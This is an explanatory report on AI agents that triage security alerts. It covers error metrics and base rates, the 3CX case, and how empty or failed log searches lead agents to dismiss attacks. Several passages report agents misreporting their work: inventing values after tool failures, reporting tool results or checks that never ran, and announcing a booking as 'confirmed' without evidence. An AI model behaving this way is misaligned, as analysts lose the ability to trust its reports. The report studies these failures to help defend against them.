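# Automated security investigations with AI: how wrong and unverified conclusions arise, spread and are caught

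## How an alert becomes a verdict, and how wrong verdicts are counted

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that monitors an organisation's computers, networks and accounts and handles signs of attack. Some organisations pay an outside provider for part of this work, often the night hours. The team relies on telemetry, the recorded activity of these computers, networks and accounts. Much of it flows into a SIEM (security information and event management) system, which collects logs and lets analysts search them. When a detection rule matches something in this data, it produces an alert, a message that some activity may be an attack.

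Alerts also come from other sources. In *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights*, Crowley (2026) asked 444 practitioners what triggers a response from their team. 86% named alerts from endpoint security software, which protects laptops and servers, 78% named automated SIEM alerts, and 77% named reports from users. 63% named evidence that analysts found by hunting for threats unprompted. Most SOCs learn of an attack because something flagged it, so an attack that sets off no alert doesn't reach them this way.

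Triage is the first examination of an alert. Tier-1 analysts usually do it, and they either close the alert as harmless (dismiss it) or escalate it to more experienced analysts in tiers 2 and 3 for deeper investigation. Escalating a harmless alert wastes a tier-2 analyst's time, but that analyst will probably notice the mistake. Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* that a dismissed attack may get no second look. The attack can then proceed undetected.

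### Why most alerts are harmless

People who write detection rules aim for broad coverage because narrow rules miss variants of an attack. Broad rules also produce many benign triggers, which are alerts where the rule correctly matches a suspicious pattern but the activity is legitimate in that organisation. The alert doesn't contain enough information to tell whether the activity is legitimate, so someone has to check the local context, such as whether an administrator who ran a password tool at midnight was doing maintenance.

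Tsegai and colleagues built a test from recorded activity in which 1,022 of 1,247 alerts were harmless. A single rule that fires on successful logins to a mail server produced 433 of them, the largest group. *When the Whole Company Adopts AI* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes a security provider's review of about 73,000 alerts set off by AI tools inside companies. Many of these tools were coding agents that open network tunnels or read stored credentials as part of ordinary work. The reviewers classed 94.1% of the alerts as noise and 0.02%, or roughly 15, as real attacks.

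The remaining 5.8% were "risks", such as a coding agent running with its permission safeguards switched off. No attacker was involved, but few security managers would want such a case closed unread. Anyone counting errors must decide beforehand whether to group these cases with attacks or with harmless activity, and organisations that decide differently will report different error rates for the same system.

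### One alert, step by step

In one kind of alert from the test by Tsegai and colleagues, a web server has sent a run of error responses to the same source address. The cause could be a badly configured program, or an attacker guessing page names to find a directory that someone forgot to protect.

At intake, the automated system receives the alert record (rule, time, server, source address) and usually adds context, such as who owns the server and whether the address has a bad reputation. It then runs searches. For example, it might query the SIEM for every request from that address in the surrounding hour, then for any that succeeded, then for unusual programs that started on the server soon afterwards. A search can return records, fail, or run correctly and match nothing, which is an empty result.

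Next, the system interprets what it found. Forty requests for administrator pages within ten seconds, for example, look like a scanning tool. In most designs the system then searches again, because each finding gives it something else to look up. It then writes a summary, such as "automated scan, no request succeeded, no further activity on the server". Each part of that summary is a claim that should be supported by retrieved records. A claim that no record supports, or that nobody has checked against the records, is an unverified conclusion, though it may still be true.

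In many systems, the model that produced the finding, a second model, a fixed rule or a person then checks it. This check is a gate if the finding must pass it before the next step can use it. The verdict is the system's conclusion on whether the alert reflects an attack. The action is what happens as a result: dismissal, escalation or containment, which is a step that limits the suspected attack, such as isolating the server or disabling an account. According to *Agentic SOC explained*, a guide by the security vendor Vectra AI, human approval comes between the verdict and the action in most real deployments. The trace is the stored sequence of queries, results, intermediate claims and verdict, which lets anyone reconstruct how a case was closed.

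A small early mistake can lead to a wrong verdict. If the second query covers the wrong hour, it returns nothing, and the summary states that no request succeeded. The reviewer finds the account coherent, and the alert is closed.

### Playbooks, classifiers and agents

Automation in SOCs is much older than language models. A playbook is a script that a person writes in advance to handle a given type of alert, with steps such as looking up the address, checking it against a list and opening a ticket. The industry calls products that run playbooks SOAR (security orchestration, automation and response). Playbooks are predictable, so they suit high-volume, well-defined work. In cases the author did not foresee, the script exits or does the wrong thing, often without anyone noticing.

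Trained classifiers and related statistical methods learn from past data what normal activity looks like, or which groups of events tend to belong together, and score new events accordingly. Some use a lot of context, but the procedure for processing it is fixed. When the available evidence is insufficient to support a conclusion, these methods cannot collect more and still produce a score.

Here, an agent is a language model that chooses and calls tools, such as log searches, over several steps. It can choose its second query based on the results of the first, and it can explain its reasoning in prose to an analyst, who can overrule the verdict. Because of this flexibility, an agent may also skip an enrichment step that a playbook would always run, stop too soon, or investigate the same alert differently from one day to the next. Its explanation reads just as smoothly when it relies on a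 search the agent never ran.

### How widely SOCs use agents

Most of the available figures come from companies with a commercial interest, and they measure different things. Crowley's survey for the training organisation SANS, which has vendor sponsors including Horizon3.ai, found that 79% of respondents use AI or machine-learning tools. That total is made up of 36% who have made the tools a defined part of SOC operations and 43% who use them outside any defined workflow. The tools include chat assistants and older classifiers, so the figures are weak evidence about agents in particular.

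*State of AI in the SOC 2026* (Kohgadai, 2026) reports that 40% of 250 security leaders and practitioners surveyed run AI in their SOC and another 56% are evaluating or piloting it. Prophet Security, which sells an AI triage product, commissioned the survey. A survey by a competitor, Dropzone AI, put full production use at 39%, according to ITPro's *Security leaders are embracing AI in the SOC*. A study sponsored by Crogl, a third vendor, found 62% adoption "in some form", according to TechSpective's *Your SOC Is Investigating Less Than Half Its Alerts Every Day* (2026). The analyst firm Gartner gave a much lower estimate, relayed by Vectra AI, that "AI SOC agents" had reached 1% to 5% of their market in June 2026. The most likely explanation for the gap is that the surveys count any use of AI, including assistants that wait for an analyst's question, and that people who answer AI surveys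 are keener on AI than their peers. Agents that investigate alerts on their own are probably much rarer than 40%.

In the Prophet survey, 57% of AI users require a person to review every verdict before closure. The remaining 43%, including 5% with no formal validation process, presumably let at least some alerts close without human review. On actions, 44% let the AI recommend steps that a person then carries out, 30% let it execute low-risk actions by itself, 13% also let it execute medium-risk actions, and 13% limit it to read-only triage. No respondent allowed full unsupervised autonomy. A policy that restricts "actions" can miss dismissals, because dismissing an alert does not feel like an action in the way that disabling an account does.

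A fair baseline for agents includes the alerts that a SOC's analysts never investigate, because leaving an alert unopened in effect dismisses it without evidence. By the vendors' own figures, the average organisation leaves 28% (Prophet), 55% (Dropzone) or 63% (Crogl) of its alerts uninvestigated. The wide spread shows that these figures are rough, and all three firms sell a remedy. Still, 60% of the Prophet respondents said that an alert they had ignored or never investigated later proved material.

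### Counting right and wrong verdicts

Suppose a SOC receives 10,000 alerts a day, of which 50 relate to attacks. An automated system dismisses 10% of the attack-related alerts and escalates 10% of the harmless ones. The day then looks like this:

| | Attack-related | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalated | 45 (true positives) | 995 (false positives) | 1,040 |
| Dismissed | 5 (false negatives) | 8,955 (true negatives) | 8,960 |
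| Total | 50 | 9,950 | 10,000 |

"Positive" here means that the system escalated the alert. Analysts often use "false positive" more loosely, for any alert that turns out to be harmless, and in that sense all 9,950 harmless alerts would count. That usage describes the detection rule rather than the triage of its alerts, which is what the table covers.

Several rates can be calculated from the four outcomes, and each serves a different purpose. The right-hand column below shows results for a comparison system that dismisses every alert without reading it.

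| Measure | Definition | The system | Dismissing everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | correct verdicts ÷ all alerts | 90% | 99.5% |
| Recall | escalated attack alerts ÷ all attack alerts | 90% | 0% |
| False-negative rate | dismissed attack alerts ÷ all attack alerts | 10% | 100% |
| Precision | escalated attack alerts ÷ all escalated alerts | 4.3% | undefined |
| Closed-case error rate | dismissed attack alerts ÷ all dismissed alerts | 0.056% | 0.5% |
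| Share sent to analysts | escalated alerts ÷ all alerts | 10.4% | 0% |

Accuracy is a useless measure here, because harmless alerts so outnumber attacks that the system that does nothing scores almost ten points higher than the working one. The closed-case error rate can also mislead. Only one in two hundred of the cases closed by the do-nothing system was an attack, even though it missed every attack. The rate is useful to someone who audits closed cases, since it determines how many they must open before they can expect to find an error (about 1,800 for the working system). Judging whether a system catches attacks requires the false-negative rate, which is hard to measure in live operation because the missed attacks are among thousands of closed cases that nobody has reopened.

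Respondents to the Prophet survey put the average investigation at about 75 minutes, so 1,040 escalations a day would take 1,300 working hours, more than any ordinary SOC has. A system can nearly always lower its false-negative rate by escalating more alerts, so neither that rate nor the share of alerts escalated means much without the other. Researchers often combine precision and recall into F1, their harmonic mean, which is high only when both are high. In the example, F1 is 0.08.

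The median organisation in the Prophet survey gets about 100 alerts a day, far fewer than ten thousand. With the same proportions, it would see an attack-related alert every second day and dismiss such an alert roughly every twenty days.

These rates count alerts, but one attack usually triggers several. The 225 attack-related alerts in the test by Tsegai and colleagues came from one campaign. Of these, 220 were scans of a website, three were service scans, and two recorded the intruder gaining higher privileges on a machine. A system that dismissed only the five alerts that weren't website scans would have a false-negative rate of 2.2%, yet it would have missed the most important part of the attack. A system that dismissed half of the scanning alerts would have a much higher rate but could still catch the intruder through the others. Judging how bad a false-negative rate is therefore requires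 breaking it down by stage of attack.

### The base-rate problem

The 4.3% precision in the example comes as a surprise to most people, given that the system is right about 90% of attacks and 90% of harmless alerts. The cause is the base rate, the share of alerts that are attack-related to begin with. Stefan Axelsson worked out what this means for intrusion detection in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), using Bayes' theorem. Write b for the base rate, r for recall and f for the share of harmless alerts that the system escalates. Then

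precision = (b × r) ÷ (b × r + (1 − b) × f)

With b = 0.005, r = 0.9 and f = 0.1, the numerator is 0.0045 and the denominator is 0.104, so precision is 4.3%. The second term in the denominator dominates because 1 − b is almost 1 while b is tiny. Perfect recall would raise precision only to 4.8%, whereas cutting the false-alarm rate f from 10% to 1% would raise it to 31%. Axelsson concluded that the ability to suppress false alarms limits a detection system's value more than the ability to recognise intrusions does. The same arithmetic applies to triaging the alerts that such systems produce.

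The base rate also limits what one can conclude from a published test, because precision and F1 change with it, while recall and the false-positive rate f, at least in principle, do not. Tsegai and colleagues report that AIDA, their experimental multi-agent system, reached a recall of 0.969 and an F1 score of 0.958 while sending 18.4% of alerts to analysts. Those figures imply a precision of about 95%, with only a dozen or so harmless alerts escalated. In that test, 18% of the alerts were attack-related. On the example's alert stream, where only 0.5% are, the same system with the same error rates would have a precision of about 30%. That would still be a very good result for a SOC.

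### A true alert among false ones: 3CX, March 2023

Analysts know from experience that most alerts are harmless, and this affects how they treat the next one. The compromise of 3CX, a maker of business telephone software, shows how this can go wrong, although it involved no AI agents.

Attackers had inserted malicious code into 3CX's desktop application, which customers received as a normal, validly signed update. From 22 March 2023, the security company SentinelOne saw a spike in detections of the application. SentinelOne's product reacted to the application's behaviour and quarantined it by default. Customers raised the detections on 3CX's forum. TechTarget's *3CX desktop app compromised, abused in supply chain attack* reports that moderators there appeared to treat them as SentinelOne's error and told customers to contact that company.

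In CyberScoop's *‘They outsmarted us.’ 3CX CEO acknowledges mistakes handling potential supply chain cyberattack*, 3CX chief executive Nick Galea said antivirus products flagged such applications quite often, so "we didn't take it that seriously". The company ran one check, uploading the file to VirusTotal, a website that scans files with many antivirus engines. None of the engines raised a warning, Galea said, "so we just left it at that".

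Guessing that the alert was false was reasonable, because earlier warnings of this kind had been harmless. The check was weaker, because SentinelOne had flagged what the program did when it ran, and a clean file scan is weak evidence about that. 3CX's own code scans had also found nothing, and Apple had checked the Mac installer for malware and approved it, but neither result explained the behaviour that had set off the alert.

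On 29 March the security company CrowdStrike publicly reported malicious activity in the application, and 3CX then told customers to uninstall it. According to ReversingLabs, another security vendor, many organisations and managed security providers had by then judged the warnings to be false positives and whitelisted the application. Whitelisting goes further than closing one alert, because the security software then lets the program run and stops raising alerts about it.

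## Gathering evidence: missing records, failed searches and checks never run

After an automated system receives an alert, it chooses which sources to search (web server logs, login records, endpoint data), what time window to cover, and which entity to search for, such as an address, an account or a file. After each result, it decides whether to search again or stop. A bad choice at any of these points can cause the system to miss an attack recorded in the logs.

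When a web server sends a run of error responses to one address, its logs show whether a request succeeded, but only endpoint data show whether a strange program started afterwards. The time window matters too. If an attacker tries one page name every ten minutes, a one-hour search covers only six guesses and misses anything the attacker does the next day.

Searching for the wrong entity can be just as damaging. Tsegai and colleagues describe an attack their system missed because it searched for a URL path that occurred only once, in the middle of a sweep through a site's directories. The search returned only the original alert, so the sweep looked like a single odd request and the system closed the case. A search for the source address would probably have found the other requests.

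### Judging from a summary or from the records

In some products, the model gives a verdict based on a summary of recent activity. *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts* (Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov, 2026) compared this with letting the model query the logs. The study used two sets of logs from the same web server, one from an attack that included scanning and password guessing and the other from a quiet period. Each set covered 30 minutes, 25 before the alert and 5 after. The alert was made up and contained only the words "Suspicious behaviour". Four small or older models judged each set 100 times.

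In the summary-only version, the model received the alert and an overview of records from Suricata, a network intrusion detection system: event counts, the most common signatures and the busiest addresses. No model identified the attack in any run. GPT-5-mini and Claude 3 Haiku answered "uncertain" nearly every time, so most of these failures weren't confident dismissals. Gemma 3 labelled everything benign, whichever logs it received.

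In the other version, the model first chose up to four queries from a prepared menu. It could add one database query of its own and had to add a keyword search of the text logs, which included login records. Ordinary code then ran the searches within the 30-minute window. A second call to the model summarised the results, and a third gave a verdict or asked for one more round. The results were far better:

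| Model | Attack logs: judged malicious | Attack logs: judged benign | Quiet logs: judged benign | Quiet logs: left uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Qwen3 30B | 95% | 3% | 85% | 14% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 94% | 0% | 89% | 10% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 81% | 4% | 52% | 48% |

The models caught the attack in about 93% of runs on average. They called the quiet logs malicious in only 2 of 400 runs, but left 43% of the quiet runs uncertain. GPT-5-mini never closed a harmless case, so analysts using it would still have to read every one.

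Help Net Security's *What researchers learned about building an LLM security workflow* credits the improvement almost entirely to the structure around the model, but the experiment can't really show that because the two versions also differed in the evidence they supplied. The strongest sign of the attack was 286 failed logins to one account. The workflow's keyword search found them, but the overview covered only Suricata's network records. A model can hardly detect password guessing from login records it isn't given, so "uncertain" was a sensible answer.

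The 93% also comes from repeated runs on a single attack. The researchers told the models to look for repeated login failures and had already chosen a half-hour window that contained the attack. The experiment therefore shows that models can recognise an obvious attack when given the right half hour of records, but it doesn't test how well they find those records themselves.

### Four events behind one sentence

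Suppose the summary of a closed case includes the sentence "No further suspicious activity on the server". Any of four events could lie behind it:

| What happened | What the sentence rests on |
|---|---|
| The search found records, and the agent judged them harmless | Evidence that a reviewer can open and reread |
| The search ran correctly and matched nothing | An empty result, whose value depends on what the search could have found |
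| The search failed, for example because it timed out | No evidence |
| The agent ran no search | No evidence, though the sentence implies a check |

The wording is the same in all four cases, so a reader needs the trace to tell them apart. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026), a proposal for specifying what company agents may do, has the system label each required piece of evidence as resolved, empty match, lookup error or stale. If a required piece isn't resolved, the agent must name what is missing and either withhold its conclusion or pass the case to a person.

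Much of this labelling needs no language model. Eilertsen and colleagues' workflow records how many queries the model planned in each run, how many ran without error and how many returned rows. If the model planned five queries and all five ran without error but returned no rows, the searches found nothing. If only two of the five ran without error, the other three failed or never ran.

A search can also return only some of the matching records, which is easy to overlook because the result looks normal. The Oslo workflow capped database queries at five rows, so five failed logins could be all of them or the first five of 286. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) describes the same problem with lookups that return only the first match, where the agent sees one record even if several exist. Returning the total count alongside the rows solves the problem with little extra work.

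### What agents did when searches came back empty

In the Oslo experiment, people had fixed the window and written most of the queries. In ALERT-BENCH, the October 2026 test by Tsegai and colleagues, the agent makes these choices. The test has 1,247 alerts, 225 of them attack-related. The researchers replayed four days of host and network activity into a working SIEM, which generated the alerts, and kept the original timestamps and host names.

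The agent starts each investigation with one alert and no other evidence. It can retrieve related alerts by rule, host and time, search for an address or user name, count alerts by field, and look for spikes or rare combinations. It can also look up which host an identifier belongs to. It must then dismiss or escalate the alert and give its reasons. The correct answers stay hidden until scoring.

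The researchers tested five common ways of organising an agent on every alert, for a total of 6,235 investigations. Each investigation used GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025.

| Approach | Procedure | Maximum searches |
|---|---|---|
| Direct-Prompt | A few searches, then a verdict in a single pass | 3 |
| ReAct | Each result guides the next search | 5 |
| Self-Consistency | Three separate ReAct investigations, then a majority vote | 15 |
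| Self-Refine | An investigation, then criticism and revision of its own verdict | 7 |
| Chain-of-Verification | An investigation, then checking questions about its own verdict | 10 |

Direct-Prompt, the simplest approach, dismissed the fewest attacks, at 40.4%, and Chain-of-Verification dismissed the most, at 70.2%, some of them at its review stage. Self-Consistency processed more than five times as much text per alert as Direct-Prompt and missed 31 more attacks. On average, no approach used all the searches it was allowed, so a higher limit alone would probably not have helped.

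In the traces, the agents dismissed attacks far more often when none of their searches returned records. ReAct dismissed 30.3% of attacks when at least one search returned records and 98.6% when none did. The corresponding figures were 37.6% and 96.2% for Self-Refine, and 27.6% and 80.0% for Direct-Prompt. The dismissal rate for harmless alerts differed by at most 2.8 percentage points, since the agents dismissed nearly all of those either way.

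More searching often led to worse decisions. ReAct escalated 86.5% of attacks when no search came back empty, but only 11.9% after two came back empty. The agent seems to treat each empty result as another reason to close the case.

This is an association, and attacks that are hard to recognise may also be ones for which records are hard to find. One comparison suggests that the searches themselves matter. Of the 120 attack alerts for which both methods retrieved records, Direct-Prompt escalated 85 and ReAct escalated 79. Overall, ReAct ended up without records much more often. However, the researchers did not test the same alert with different search results, and the group without records may include investigations in which queries failed.

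The available tools could have caught most of the missed attacks. At least one of the five approaches escalated 199 of the 225 attacks, and all five missed the other 26. The logs contained an otherwise identical line from harmless activity for only three attacks. Missing records explain only part of the failure, because the agent had retrieved records in 391 of the 602 attack investigations it wrongly dismissed.

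### Less evidence behind dismissals

Since a dismissed alert may get no second look, an agent should ideally search harder before dismissing an alert than before escalating it. The five approaches didn't do this. Each averaged between 0.86 and 1.25 times as many searches before a dismissal as before an escalation.

Four of the five agents had less evidence when they dismissed a case than when they escalated one, counting only searches that returned records. ReAct averaged 0.92 such searches before a dismissal and 1.24 before an escalation. For Chain-of-Verification, the averages were 1.68 and 2.55. Part of this gap is natural, because a real attack often leaves more records to find, and finding one leads to the next. But these agents were not designed to search more fully before dismissing a case. AIDA, the researchers' own system, is designed to do so, and it made about twice as many searches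 before dismissing as before escalating.

All five approaches ran on the same model. Newer models may choose better searches, which would reduce the number of empty results caused by poor queries. But an agent would still require more evidence for a dismissal only if its designers asked for that or the model had learned to do so.

### When an empty result is evidence

An agent that dismisses alerts after finding nothing will usually be right because most alerts are harmless. In ALERT-BENCH, 1,148 investigations ended in dismissal without a single retrieved record, and the alert was harmless in 937 of them (82%). Dismissing every alert in the sample without investigating would have been right about as often, since 82% of all the alerts were harmless.

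Pooled over the five approaches, 211 of the 1,148 dismissals made after finding nothing (18.4%) were attacks, slightly above the 18.0% share of attacks in the whole sample. An agent that closed the same number of alerts at random, without searching, would have done about as well.

Bayes' theorem makes it clear what a useful empty result would look like. The relevant quantity is the likelihood ratio:

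likelihood ratio = chance of an empty result if the alert is an attack ÷ chance of an empty result if it is harmless

The odds of an attack after the search equal the odds before it multiplied by this ratio. A ratio near zero makes an attack much less likely, while a ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged. In ALERT-BENCH, agents made a no-record dismissal in 211 of 1,125 attack investigations (18.8%) and 937 of 5,110 harmless ones (18.3%), so the ratio was 1.02. It excludes no-record cases that the agents escalated, and it may hide differences between approaches or types of alert.

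Empty results can be much more informative than that. Suppose an alert reports an unusual login to a laptop, and 18% of such alerts are attacks. Suppose also that an intruder would start a remote-control program within the hour in 95% of cases, and an ordinary user in 5%. The agent searches the endpoint data for such a program and finds none. What this is worth depends on how many laptops send endpoint data to the SIEM, assuming that the agent doesn't know which ones do:

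| Laptops that send data | Empty if attack | Empty if harmless | Likelihood ratio | Chance of attack after the search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 5% | 95% | 0.05 | 1.1% |
| 60% | 43% | 97% | 0.44 | 8.9% |
| None | 100% | 100% | 1 | 18% |

An empty search result is good grounds for closing the case when the SIEM has full coverage, but the agent sees the same output when there is no coverage and it has learned nothing. Anyone writing a checking rule therefore has to know which hosts and log types the SIEM actually covers. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* likewise lets an empty match count as a verified negative only where the source's coverage justifies it.

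Several empty results aren't necessarily stronger evidence than one. If a host never reports to a source, searching that source for the host's activity returns nothing whether or not the host was attacked. Each search therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1, and so do three searches combined. To learn more, the agent has to search a different source, or search for a different trace that an attacker would probably have left.

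What an empty search result means also depends on the type of alert. An attacker whose scan finds no weakness may do nothing further, so a search for later activity can come back empty whether the alert came from a real scan or a harmless error. The only evidence may be in the alert itself, such as the name of a scanning tool in the web request. Tsegai and colleagues therefore instruct AIDA not to treat a lack of corroborating events as a sign that such an alert is benign.

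#### Missing sources and wrong clocks

Logs can be missing from search results because nobody connected the host to the SIEM, a software update changed a field name, the collection program crashed, or the SIEM has already deleted records from that date. The agent's query is valid in each case, so the SIEM may report success and return zero rows.

Wrong clocks can also make a search miss records. If a server's clock is an hour slow, it stamps an event from 14:20 as 13:20, and a search from 14:00 to 15:00 misses it. In many places, confusing local time with UTC (the common reference time) shifts the search window by several hours. Even with correct clocks, an agent that searches a minute after the alert may miss records that arrive in batches every ten minutes.

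A simple safeguard is to run a search that should succeed. If the agent can't find the event that set off the alert, the window, clock, field name or source is probably wrong. If a busy host normally sends hundreds of records an hour and has sent none, its log collection has probably stopped. A query can pass this check and still be too narrow, as in the missed directory sweep, where the search found only the original alert.

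### Failed searches that produce answers

An agent can retry a failed search or report the gap if it detects the failure, but it may miss a failure that looks like a success. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) tested this with requests for values that only an internal system could supply, such as an account balance or a server's processor load. The model had to call a tool to get the value, and the tool never returned a usable one.

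With Gemini 2.5 Flash, a model from 2025, 14.1% of the answers were misleading. Nearly all of these stated a value that the tool's result did not support. When the tool reported an error or a timeout, none of the answers were misleading. When it reported "ok" but returned something unusable, the rate was 45.3% for a blacked-out value, 23.3% for a corrupted one and 8.1% for an empty result. The tools were simple stand-ins and none of the tasks were security investigations, so the percentages won't carry over to a SOC. But the pattern matters for how a SOC connects its tools, because some SIEM interfaces also return a normal-looking result when permissions are missing or data is unavailable.

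The researchers then added an instruction to write a line before the answer stating whether retrieval was "OK" or "FAILED". Misleading answers fell from 14.1% to 0.87%. The instruction counts an empty result as a failure, which suits a request for a bank balance. In a SOC, it would hide whether a search had found no matches or had broken, so a version for alert investigation would need a third status for searches that worked but matched nothing.

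A tool can signal only the failures it can detect. *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) points out that a search tool cannot detect its own failures the way an ordinary program interface can. It cannot tell when the right document is missing from its index. A SIEM has a similar problem with records it never received.

Incomplete tool results seem more dangerous than denied access. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) had four agents work with real files, databases and a local web server, and made chosen tool calls fail. The agents stated a wrong or unsupported answer as fact in 17.3% of 2,100 such runs. The rate was 38.3% when the tool returned only part of the data, compared with 15.3% when the system denied permission and 6.1% when a database was locked. In one run, an agent received half the rows, added them up correctly and reported total revenue of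 $32,000 when the answer was $48,750.

The researchers also kept the task and the point of failure fixed and changed only what the tool returned. Invented answers appeared in 35.2% of runs with misleading partial data, 19.8% with an empty result and 16.0% with a clear denial. The rate of invented answers therefore depended on what the tool returned, not only on the task's difficulty.

Sethi and colleagues found the opposite for truncated results: only 3.5% of answers were misleading. This is probably because truncation in their test removed the requested value, so the model could detect that it was missing. Kaynar and colleagues cut the data so that the rest still looked complete. Log searches carry this same risk whenever a row limit leaves out records without a notice.

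In 91% of the runs with partial or malformed data, agents repeated the affected call at most once. An agent can follow an instruction to report unavailable data and never invent a value only if it notices that data is missing. Adding this instruction lowered the overall rate from 17.3% to 13.7%, but the rate for partial data did not improve, going from 38% to 40%.

The agents ranged from Llama 3.1 8B, an old and small model, to DeepSeek-V4. DeepSeek-V4 invented answers least often, in 5.5% of all runs but 27.2% of runs with partial data. Better models help, but a SOC would be unwise to rely on them to spot a truncated log.

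### Checks that never ran

Finally, an agent may report a check it never made. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes an example from outside security, in which an agent booking flights clicked through the pages without taking the snapshots that would have shown it what they contained. It then announced success and entered the flights in a calendar as "confirmed", although nothing in the trace showed that they had been booked.

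Sometimes the software around a model allows it to report results from tools that never ran. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) examined 13 mostly older models with simulated calendar, weather, medical and retail tools. Depending on the model, it reported tool results in 0% to 42.5% of traces although no tool had run. The main cause was a flaw in how the program read the model's output. If a model wrote a tool request and a final answer in the same output, the program took the answer and ended the task without running the request.

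A model can write a proper-looking query and then make up the result. To a reviewer who skims the stored text, this looks like a completed search. The program should therefore stop the model as soon as it has written a tool request, run the tool, and only then let the model continue. The trace should also record the tool's response separately from the model's text, so that a reviewer can see whether the tool responded.

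Elastic, a company that sells a SIEM and AI tools for it, found the same kind of behaviour in security tasks. Its engineers placed a simulated intrusion in a working system and gave more than two dozen models the same 21 requests. One file in the intrusion had the fingerprint of EICAR, a harmless test file that antivirus engines flag by design, so looking up that fingerprint on VirusTotal gives the same clear result every time.

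Some models declared the EICAR file malicious or benign without calling VirusTotal. A model could give the right answer from memory because EICAR's fingerprint is widely published, but the conclusion would still be unverified, and relying on memory would fail on a file the model had never come across. Some models invented a risk score for a computer or user when a tool for retrieving the real score was available, and others described a good investigation plan but did not carry it out.

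Elastic reports that these invented checks occur in security work, but not how often. Its scores for newer models don't show how often either. As of November 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 9 out of 10 for threat hunting, which includes writing and running searches, but only 4 for alert analysis. Claude Opus 5 scored 9 for both, and the newer Claude Opus 5.5 scored 9 for threat hunting and 7 for alert analysis. Elastic doesn't publish the reasons for each score, and a low one could reflect a skipped lookup, a wrong verdict or thin advice. Anyone choosing a model for a SOC would have to read its traces to find out which.

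## Reading the evidence: misread logs, false suspicion and text written by the attacker

An agent can retrieve the right records and still draw the wrong conclusion from them. Host logs record small events, such as a process starting another process, writing a file or opening a network connection. An investigator wants to know about behaviour, for example whether someone stole passwords. To infer behaviour from these events, a model has to decide which events belong together, what activity they add up to and whether that activity was legitimate. The log often doesn't contain enough information to decide, so the model fills the gaps with general knowledge about what attacks look like.

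*Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (Anand, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from harmless Windows logs. The computer had run a script called invis.vbs and batch files (lists of commands) called login_keys_64bit.bat and popup_keys_64bit.bat. GPT-5 mini took the names as strong signs of a program that captures passwords or keystrokes, but the names didn't show what the files actually did.

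### How a correct record leads to a wrong claim

| Correct record | Wrong claim | Possible harmless cause |
|---|---|---|
| A scheduled task named "clear_logs" ran | An intruder is erasing traces | Routine clean-up of old logs |
| A server sent 40 GB to an outside address | Someone is stealing data | The nightly backup |
| An administrator logged in two minutes before a service crashed | The login caused the crash | Coincidence |
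| One account logged in seven times in three minutes | Someone is using a stolen password | A mail program reconnecting |

The backup and crash examples are invented, but models made the other two mistakes in published tests. Each claim sounds reasonable because the record in its row fits an attack. However, harmless activity may produce the same record just as often, so the strength of the evidence depends on its likelihood ratio, as it does with an empty search.

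The seven logins come from Tsegai and colleagues. GPT-4.1 was investigating a successful login to a mail account from an internal address, which the SIEM had rated 3 out of 15 for severity. It found six more logins to the same account, concluded that they were too close together for a person to have made them, and proposed that the alert was an attack, with a stated confidence of 0.95. It also cited "Valid Accounts", the name for the abuse of real accounts in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack techniques.

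That label applies to every successful login, so it can't distinguish an intruder from an employee (its likelihood ratio is 1). None of the 433 alerts from this rule in ALERT-BENCH was an attack. A later step corrected the mistake, but an analyst who saw only the proposal would have read a well-known technique name next to a very high confidence figure.

Large volumes of traffic mislead models in a similar way. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues, 2026) tested how 11 models investigated recorded incidents, including port scans, in which someone tries many network ports to see which services respond. Stronger models looked for the pattern of a scan, while weaker models picked the address that had sent the most packets, which could equally belong to a busy file server.

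### How often models see attacks in harmless logs

Anand and colleagues built AuditBench to measure how well models read logs that someone else has selected. It has 51 scenarios, 15 of which contain only harmless activity. The researchers recorded 25 scenarios on their own Windows and Linux machines (the lab data) and took 26 from OpTC, a large public collection of logs from the US defence research agency DARPA. Five of the harmless OpTC scenarios are built around false alarms from an existing intrusion detector, so they resemble real triage work.

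The models had four tasks: classifying the activity as an attack or a false alarm, and finding persistence (a way for the attacker to keep access), lateral movement (a step from one machine to another) and exfiltration (the theft of data). The software split long logs into chunks, usually of 400 lines, and the model judged each chunk separately. It rated suspicion as low, medium or high, and only "high" counted as an alarm.

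The results for the classification task were:

| Model | Lab: attacks caught | Lab: harmless chunks flagged | OpTC: attacks caught | OpTC: harmless chunks flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 5 of 5 | 0 of 21 | 5 of 5 | 24 of 145 (17%) |
| GPT-5 mini | 2 of 5 | 0 of 21 | 5 of 5 | 12 of 145 (8%) |
| GPT-5 | 5 of 5 | 3 of 21 (14%) | 5 of 5 | 12 of 145 (8%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5 of 5 | 18 of 21 (86%) | 5 of 5 | 115 of 145 (79%) |
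| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5 of 5 | 18 of 21 (86%) | 5 of 5 | 116 of 145 (80%) |

The two Gemini models caught every attack, but this is very weak evidence of skill, because an attack counted as caught if the model flagged any chunk of its logs, even one that didn't contain the attack. Flagging chunks at random as often as Gemini did would have caught all five lab attacks more than 80% of the time. At GPT-5's rate, random flagging would have caught all five only about 2% of the time, so GPT-5's perfect score is much better evidence of skill.

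The samples are small. The 21 lab chunks come from five harmless cases, and a single missed attack lowers recall by 20 percentage points. Even if the chunks were independent, GPT-5's 3 out of 21 would be compatible with a true rate from about 5% to 35%. The gap between Gemini and the other models appears in both datasets and is too large to be luck. The order of the other three is much less certain, since Llama had no false alarms on the lab data but twice as many as GPT-5 on OpTC. All five models date from 2025, so the table is a poor guide to which company's current model to buy.

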